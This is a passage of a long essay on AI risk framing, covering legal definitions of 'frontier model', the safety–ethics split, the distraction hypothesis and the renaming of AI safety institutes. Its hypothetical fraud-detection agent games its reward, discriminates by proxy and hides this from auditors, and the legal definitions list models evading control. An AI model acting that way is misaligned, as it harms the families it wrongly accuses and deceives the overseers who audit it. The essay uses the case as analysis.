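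The American government first used a different term. Forrest notes in *The Knowns and Unknowns of Crossing the AI Frontier* that President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 referred to "dual-use" foundation models where others wrote "frontier". Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the term lost its main place in federal policy. A term may therefore not last even if it gets into an official document, though a president can revoke an order far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

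In California, the word "frontier" stayed in use after the bill that introduced it failed. The California Legislature's SB 1047 was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, although its main rules applied to "covered models". Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a working group on "AI Frontier Models". A California State Assembly analysis recounts how this led to a narrower bill, SB 53, and describes frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems.

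Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model that its developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations). This differs from both earlier meanings because it doesn't refer to danger or to other models. A model therefore remains a "frontier model" in law even after newer ones far surpass it.

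The law covers danger with a separate term, "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a certain kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
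- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Fifty deaths is far short of an existential catastrophe, but anyone who had followed that debate would recognize the incidents on the list, particularly a model evading control.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with different wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The term also covered models that cost more than $5 million if they were made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one. The act was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage.

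Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after negotiating changes. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the whole article with text that largely copies California's. It dropped the cost requirement and the references to distilled models. It also replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The new term is more alarming, but its definition requires half as many victims. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, less than three months after its introduction, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

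Other lawmakers have copied California's definition. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that an Illinois law, SB 315, and a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives use a matching one.

The White House then went back to defining the term by danger. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says officials will identify these models with a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". The director of the National Security Agency decides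 which models qualify, according to Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Because the test is secret, the public can't check what "frontier" means here.

The nerve-agent model and the harmless one show how far apart the definitions are. The table assumes that the harmless model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and the nerve-agent model took fewer.

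| Definition | What makes a model "frontier" | Cheap nerve-agent model | Advanced, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and co-authors, July 2023 | Dangerous capabilities | Yes | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Better than the best existing models | No | Yes |
| UK government, October 2023, and Seoul, 2024 | As good as the best models, or better | No | Yes |
| California, 2025, and New York, 2026 | Computing power | No | Yes |
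| New York, 2025 | Computing power and cost, or distillation from such a model | Yes | Yes |
| US executive order, 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | No | No |

Only two of the definitions cover the nerve-agent model, and New York repealed one of them just over three months after Hochul signed it.

### The same idea under another name

The European Union wrote a similar idea into law without using the word "frontier". Its AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI" models, which display "significant generality" and can do many different tasks competently. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Maldonado explains that the Act presumes this risk above a certain amount of computing power, but lets developers argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, much as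 Britain defined frontier AI for the Bletchley summit.

On paper, the EU's "systemic risk" is broader than California's "catastrophic risk" because it includes serious harm to fundamental rights. The difference is smaller in practice. Maldonado notes that the EU's code of practice narrows systemic risk to weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first three are close to California's list.

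In Entman's terms, the American laws contain a fairly complete framing. The problem is a disaster that kills dozens of people or causes a billion dollars in damage, the cause is a very capable model, and the remedy is a set of duties for the company that built it. Maldonado contrasts this with laws on discrimination and surveillance, which depend on how people use a system. She wants to keep the two kinds of law separate so that "frontier" doesn't become a catch-all. The EU's rules for the most capable models contain much the same framing without using the word "frontier", so the word can't have created it.

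### Is this the strongest case of lock-in?

"Frontier AI" clearly meets the criterion that alternatives were available. The British taskforce had "foundation model" in its name until officials removed it, Biden's White House used "dual-use", and the EU still uses "general-purpose AI". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists 69 terms for advanced AI systems, with 101 definitions.

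The evidence that "frontier AI" benefited from a head start is poor. "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" were both established in policy debates before July 2023, and "frontier AI" overtook them, at least in Britain and America. Its powerful sponsors included the biggest AI companies and a government that was about to host a summit. The early advocates played only an indirect part. Some of the researchers who defined the term came out of the advocates' institutions, but the definition dates from seven months after ChatGPT's release.

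Reinforcement is easier to show for "frontier AI" than for "existential risk" or "doomer". California's lawmakers wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already established "frontier AI frameworks" as an industry best practice, and then required large developers to have them. New York copied California, and Illinois followed. Each new law makes the wording more attractive to the next legislature, because companies' lawyers and compliance departments would rather deal with one set of terms than four. This is the coordination that Pierson describes.

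It is hard to say whether anyone could drop the word "frontier" now. Changing it would mean amending several laws, including many other terms that contain it, such as "large frontier developer". Companies would have to rename documents they have only just published. That is more work than giving up "p(doom)" would take. But New York's lawmakers replaced an entire article in under three months, and replaced the term "critical harm" in the process. They could have replaced "frontier" too, but there's no sign that they wanted to.

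The case for lock-in would be stronger if people who disliked the word "frontier" felt they had to use it. Something like this has happened with "AGI". Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, in a remark quoted below the 2023 guide, regretted that "we've chosen to double down on the term AGI", which he found confusing. Maldonado, by contrast, thinks the legal definitions of "frontier model" have no strong technical basis, but she wants Congress to order a better definition rather than replace the term. People who want to regulate the leading models need a name for them, and "frontier" is a fairly good one.

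A law's definition of a term can change while the term stays the same, as New York's did. An older example is the United States' restriction on exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that officials had to update the threshold six times in a decade because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. The name survived because officials could adjust its meaning. The same review warns that "locking in the wrong terms" can have serious consequences for lawmakers, but its example is a number that went out of date, which is a problem with the definition rather than the word.

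"Frontier" is therefore the strongest candidate for lock-in among the expressions for AI risk, though its meaning is hardly fixed. The word may still influence which definitions people consider. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". An official who thought that cheap models like the nerve-agent one had become the main danger would struggle to fit them into that instruction. The legislature foresaw this problem and wrote that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

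## The split between existential risk and present harms

The American laws on frontier models deal with disasters and leave discrimination and surveillance to other laws. Researchers have divided AI's dangers in a similar way. People in "AI safety" mostly worry that humans will lose control of very capable systems or use them to cause a catastrophe. People in "AI ethics" mostly worry about harm AI already does, such as when a hiring program gives women lower scores. Journalists and politicians often treat the two as rival camps. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) call this tension a "responsible AI divide" and think it increasingly affects which risks governments and companies prioritise.

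### Near-term and long-term

The camps had other names before ChatGPT. Baum (2018) called them "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. Several of AI's founders were futurists who expected machines to match human thought fairly soon. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems, and talk of human-level machines became slightly embarrassing.

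Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made talk of existential risk from AI respectable again in 2014, and a backlash followed. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in the *New York Times* that hand-wringing about an existential threat was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Critics were thus already calling existential risk a distraction six years before ChatGPT came out.

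Academics mostly wrote about "near-term" and "long-term" issues. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* describes "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and argues that it is a mistake to see their concerns as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the two labels ran together four different questions:

- Capabilities: is the worry about today's AI or about much more advanced systems?
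- Impacts: do the effects come now or far in the future?
- Certainty: is the problem well understood or speculative?
- Extremity: does the researcher care about harms of every size, or mainly about enormous ones?

People who think in terms of two camps tend to assume that a person's views on separate questions about AI risk go together. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts said that superhuman AI was a long way off. But Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether it was useful to work on the problem yet.

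### Cases that belong to both camps

Researchers on both sides of the split could object to the same AI system. A government could use AI to read every message, recognise every face and arrest anyone who tries to organise a protest, all without a machine cleverer than people. A researcher in AI ethics would object to the arrests, including those of innocent people whose faces the software confused with others. Bostrom would call the result an existential catastrophe if the system worked so well that no opposition could ever form again anywhere.

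Or suppose a welfare office uses an AI agent to look for fraud and rewards it for the money it recovers. Immigrants rarely appeal, so the agent accuses them more often than other people. Officials forbid it to use nationality, so it uses surnames instead, and it hides this from the auditors because audits lower its score. The case combines discrimination, a classic problem in AI ethics, with a machine deceiving its overseers, a classic problem in AI safety. Fixing the bias in the data wouldn't stop the agent from hiding things, and an off switch wouldn't help much if nobody checked whom the agent was accusing.

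| Case | AI it requires | When the harm comes | How certain it is | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Today's | Now | Well documented | Individual applicants |
| Surveillance state | Today's | Now, and perhaps for ever | The surveillance is certain, its permanence isn't | A country, or everyone |
| Fraud agent that hides its bias | Today's, or slightly better | Now | The bias is familiar, the hiding less so | Thousands of families |
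| Runaway superintelligence | Much better | Later, and for ever | Speculative | Everyone |

Only the hiring software and the runaway superintelligence fit neatly under the labels "present harms" and "existential risk". Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which present harms build up until society collapses, doesn't fit either label.

### The pause letter and the parrots

The quarrel reached a much larger audience in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month pause. The letter mixed the two camps' worries. It asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. It also called for watermarks on synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm. The prominent signatories included Nate Soares,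 who runs Yudkowsky's institute, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

The first work in the letter's first footnote was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The title compares the models to parrots that string words together by probability. All four authors rejected the letter within days.

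They did agree with some of the letter. In a statement quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they noted that they had proposed some of the same measures, including watermarks, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They particularly disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because such language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. A summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*), attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations". In Entman's terms, the two sides shared some remedies but disagreed about the problem and its cause.

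In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". The Future of Life Institute denied ignoring them, and its FAQ about the letter listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among AI's harms. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

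Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter, had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential threats by influencing decisions about climate change and nuclear war. She too complained about the letter's use of her work, even though she believed in existential risk. She was also worried about present harms, so it would be hard to assign her to either camp.

### What exactly gets distracted?

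The distraction hypothesis needs three steps:

1. Talk of existential risk attracts something scarce, such as public attention, money or lawmakers' time.
2. Without that talk, the same attention, money or time would have gone to present harms.
3. Present harms therefore get less of it, and people suffer as a result.

The second step is much harder to show than the first. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a year about AI, all on present harms. Talk of extinction then makes AI a bigger subject, and 40 per cent of the stories are about extinction. If the newspaper now prints 150 stories, 90 are about present harms, ten fewer than before. If it prints 200, 120 are about present harms, 20 more than before. A critic who looks only at the 40 per cent can't tell which has happened.

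*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the popular press's argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, and lists four ways this might happen. Such talk might increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, help companies steer discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of these. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. One of the researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group isn't disinterested.

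In a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People harmed by AI have made the same complaint from their own experience, in a coalition letter on the website of the advocacy group Free Press. They had faced discrimination and surveillance, and some were in exile. They wrote that official consultations treat their concerns as negligible because they talk about real danger and "not science fiction".

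**Money and talent.** The best case for this version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on present and future risks could be complementary in theory. They argue that the two stop being complementary once someone multiplies a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live. If, as Bostrom calculated, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives, a fairer welfare system can't compete. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put $336 million into AI safety research.

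This is a good reason to expect longtermist donors to neglect present harms, but it doesn't show that they took money away from work on those harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator, so if it had never heard of AI risk, it might well have spent the $336 million on malaria or pandemics. The hypothesis is more plausible for talent, because a graduate student in machine learning could easily work on either kind of problem and will probably go where the jobs are.

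Sarah Myers West said that the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", in a remark reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*. As an example of access to legislators, Müller and Spielkamp note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

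Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in an article for AlgorithmWatch, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that AI executives talk up future dangers so that present ones look small and only their companies seem able to handle the technology. He considers this a new strategy, different from that of the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Seconds after repeating the extinction warning in 2023, Ursula von der Leyen praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

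His argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, and he doubts there was one. He thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it. Müller and Spielkamp explain why the story would suit them. A company's profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if everyone dies, whereas a rule against discrimination costs the company money this year.

The pause letter is poor evidence for this, although Kayser-Bril uses it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic aren't on its list of prominent signatories, and those who signed it asked for new regulators and legal liability, which people trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do. The extinction statement of May 2023 fits his account better, because all three signed it and it committed them to nothing. But von der Leyen could have wanted a weaker AI Act for other reasons, such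 as keeping European companies competitive.

Defenders of existential risk work reply that concern about either problem helps efforts on the other. In the year he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's 2023 order also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that politicians can deal with both problems. They admit that some trade-offs between the two are real, since removing prejudice from training data may do nothing about a machine that resists control.

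Some people on the ethics side agree. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser in Biden's White House, belongs to a policy group that says both present harms and uncertain future hazards need urgent attention. She cited the group's view when she shared a statement against AI harms. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, the signers included Gebru and researchers at Google DeepMind.

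The examples from Newsom and Biden rule out the extreme claim that talk of extinction keeps every other issue from getting attention. They can't show that present harms got as much attention as they would have without such talk. Someone could settle that for a particular law by tracing how lawmakers spent their time and which clauses they dropped, but neither side has done this.

### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

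Public attention is easier to study. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick ones to fit the results.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were all about AI as an existential threat in one group, its immediate dangers in another, and its benefits in the third. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ between groups.

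Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, participants who read about extinction should have rated those harms lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of the existential headlines when first measured | Effect in June |
|---|---|---|
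| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are in the opposite direction from what the distraction hypothesis predicts, though only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would look significant by chance alone at the usual threshold.

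The exception is the drop in perceived impact in the May experiment, which just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). The larger June experiment found no such drop. But half the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so the results don't quite rule out an effect in Britain.

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They still considered immediate harms more likely. They gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact, so they may not have been picturing the end of humanity.

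This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, at least not right away. The experiments didn't test whether an editor who runs a story on extinction drops one on discrimination, and they didn't look at grants or laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

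### Do the camps work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. Of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. They scored each author by combining the author's papers.

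Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within one camp, between people "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics. That can't be right. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent counted as mixed. A pure safety author also can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because the joint paper would have given at least one of them a keyword from the other list. Any collaboration between the camps must therefore involve a mixed author whom they assigned to one side.

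Their other percentages also support this. They found that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. Dividing 1,000 collaborations into 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between the two would produce both percentages and the total of 83.1 per cent, with none left for a separate mixed group.

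The 83.1 per cent is therefore better understood as how often people work with others who lean the same way. It would be about 50 per cent if two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, so the preference looks strong, but the method exaggerates it. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, which makes them more likely to be placed on the same side. Sorting papers by keyword also makes two groups that do similar work in different words look like separate camps.

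Another of Roytburg and Miller's headline findings is that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the camps. In the detailed results, the 5 per cent are authors, not papers, and they lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, whatever their camp.

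A more convincing result is that only about 17 per cent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. The camps are somewhat separate, but much less so than the headline figures suggest.

The study is also weak evidence against the idea that safety took talent from ethics, because it found slightly more pure ethics papers (2,959) than pure safety papers (2,874). However, two of the three specialist conferences in the sample lean towards ethics, and nobody knows how many ethics papers there would have been without the interest in safety.

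### The people who reject both

The two-camp picture leaves out people who think the main danger is too much caution. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups by reading one text from each. A text from Yudkowsky's institute represents people concerned with existential risk, one from Gebru's institute represents critics of present harms, and Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible with little regulation.

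Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem. He sees existential risk and technology ethics as obstacles, and Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". The other two groups have more in common with each other than with him, because both believe that some machines shouldn't exist. Yudkowsky's institute wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence, and Gebru's thinks that people should be able to refuse harmful technology even when it is feasible.

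The third group, the accelerationists, also complicates the distraction hypothesis. If accelerationists persuade a government to drop rules for AI, both present harms and extinction get less attention. Oldenburg and Papyshev see accelerationist influence in President Trump's order of January 2025, which said the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". People worried about existential risk are probably not to blame for any neglect of discrimination after that order.

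Oldenburg and Papyshev use only one text to represent each group, and Yudkowsky's institute is much more pessimistic than most people who worry about extinction. They also argue that all three groups treat the future as practically fixed unless people adopt that group's remedy. This seems unfair to two of the groups, since a doctor who says a patient will get worse without treatment isn't a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit they don't know how the groups' ideas reach policymakers.

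### Did the words cause the split?

Baum explains the split mostly by each group's motives, and vocabulary plays little part. Most AI researchers wanted testable problems and worried that talking about distant ones would make them look less respectable. Many futurists started from ethics, reasoning that if all lives matter equally, future people should come first because there will be far more of them. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality leads other people to fight racial bias.

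He also notes a similar split in nanotechnology, which suggests that such a split can arise without the words used about AI. But the two cases aren't fully independent. Bostrom first presented the idea of existential risk to a nanotechnology group, so some of the same futurists took part in both debates.

Training and money also contributed to the split. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and effective altruism, and AI ethics to critical theory and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher tends to look for an old injustice that the system reproduces, so they would often disagree even if they used the same words.

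Still, vocabulary probably made the split worse. Bender, Gebru and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors shared some of the pause letter's aims but were put off partly by its phrase "digital minds". Prunkl and Whittlestone's example of Etzioni and Bostrom suggests that the labels also lead people to argue against positions nobody holds.

Researchers proposed several alternatives to the two camps. In 2018 Baum suggested dividing people by whether they cared about AI's effects on society at all, which would have put most people in both camps on the same side. Prunkl and Whittlestone offered their four questions in 2020. *Bridging the gap* borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. But the division had the advantage of coming first, since Crawford and others were arguing about it by 2016.

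People's careers reinforce the split more than words do. A student joins one group, publishes at its conferences, applies to its funders and meets future co-authors within it. Roytburg and Miller wrote their paper for a conference set up to bring safety and ethics together, and point out that even its call for papers tends to put the two in separate tracks.

The split is hard for researchers to cross because they have to learn new methods and find new colleagues, but the labels are easier to drop. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, replaced the two camps with four categories (technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research) to avoid excluding anyone.

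## Attempts to replace the early framings, and what message tests show

People who dislike an early framing can change a word but keep roughly the same warning, as when a campaigner says "extinction" instead of "existential risk". They can also rename the organisation that works on the problem, or open with a different danger, such as the one chatbots pose to children. In Entman's terms, only opening with a different danger necessarily gives the audience a new problem.

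### From "friendly AI" to "alignment"

In 2001 Yudkowsky's institute called its subject "Friendly AI", the study of how to make advanced AI systems that help people and don't harm them. By 2014 the field was growing and the staff wanted a more neutral name. "Friendly" also suggested that the whole problem was giving a machine kind values, and they wanted researchers to consider confining it or limiting its abilities too. They also disliked Bostrom's term, "the control problem".

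Drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to someone from the institute in the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The same person recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment", but Russell told another participant that he hadn't coined it. Both accounts may be right, since two other researchers had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 paper that few people cited.

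Others took a few years to follow. Paul Christiano renamed his blog from AI Control to AI Alignment in 2017, at the institute's suggestion. According to another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the term became popular in 2018, when Rohin Shah started a newsletter with "alignment" in its name and the Alignment Forum website opened. Wikipedia's editors adopted the term in 2020, and OpenAI and DeepMind adopted it too.

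Early advocates had therefore replaced their own founding term after 13 years. This was easier because so few people were writing about the subject. In terms of the urn, the count was closer to 15:5 than to 1500:500, so one institute and a few sympathetic bloggers could change the ratio.

They had much less success in settling what the new word meant. Arbital's *AI alignment*, a reference page, uses it for all research into getting good outcomes from advanced AI. Christiano uses it for getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. Suppose a machine would kill everyone if it knew how, but its builders have kept it too ignorant to do so, and it does useful work instead. Research that achieved this would count as alignment under Arbital's definition, but Christiano would call the machine misaligned. A machine that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders would be aligned in Christiano's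 sense, however bad the outcome.

The meaning of "alignment" widened again after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, explains that GPT-3 could translate the names of fruit into French if a user typed the start of a list, but it didn't follow instructions. Researchers used alignment techniques to turn models like it into products anyone could use, and many then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a chatbot to follow instructions. Krueger objects that the looser uses all make the situation sound better than it is. A company can call its model "aligned" because the model seems well behaved, without being able to show that it would still behave well if it became much more capable.

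"AI safety" has a similar history. Krueger writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to gain respectability, because it also covered things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing. It worked well enough that some of them had to coin "AI existential safety" for what they had originally meant. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. *Don't call it AI alignment* proposes going back to "AI safety" and using "AI control", the name Christiano gave up, for the technical problem.

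### Two institutes with new names

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute had grown out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, so this was its fourth name in less than two years.

In the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute's work "won't change", but the press release also announced a new team to study criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

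Those statements are consistent only if the institute had already been doing little about bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, more or less confirmed this by saying that its focus had been on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, still had grounds for complaint, because the government had withdrawn a promise even if no project ended. He pointed out in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously committed to tackling a wider range of harms through Hogarth's institute.

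Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name matched what the public expects of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes. Near the end, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore them.

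All the dangers listed in the press release involve people misusing AI. The early advocates' main worry, a machine that nobody can control, appears only in the letter, which far fewer people will have read. The word "security" makes that worry easier to leave out, because people usually think of security as protection against an enemy.

The American change was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would test for "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American AI with that of adversaries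 and resist foreign regulation it considered burdensome.

Loss of control isn't on the list, and a danger that nobody has seen yet may not count as demonstrable. The centre's staff are supposed to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but the phrase appears in a task about adversaries' systems.

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie nevertheless described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. MacKenzie had a reason to stress continuity, having written the piece for an advocacy group that wants government testing to survive. The tests for weapons and hacking support MacKenzie's description, but the instruction to fight other countries' regulations is harder to describe as a safety institute's core mission.

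Krueger blames the Trump administration and technology interests for conflating "AI safety" with "wokeness", which he says led to some rebranding as "AI security". Lutnick's remark about censorship fits this explanation. Kyle gave no such reason, though he announced the British change less than four weeks after Trump took office. He also dropped bias as a concern.

The old word, "safety", is still in use outside government. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The official described cybersecurity tests, but the headline called them safety tests.

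### Eighteen messages and 1,063 Americans

Changing the lead concern is a bigger revision, and some advocates now have data to argue for it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

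Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message therefore appeared about 3,500 times across the survey (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). With the simplest scoring method, a message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would score (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.2.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. The three messages about children did about equally well, so the topic seemed to matter more than the phrasing. Messages about weapons did modestly. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

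Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. But millions of people campaigned against nuclear war, which is also deadly and hard to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that campaigners in the 1980s could point to Hiroshima, and that many of their listeners remembered the Second World War. This is a fair answer, but a test that asks people to choose between sentences can't show which of the reasons, if any, is correct.

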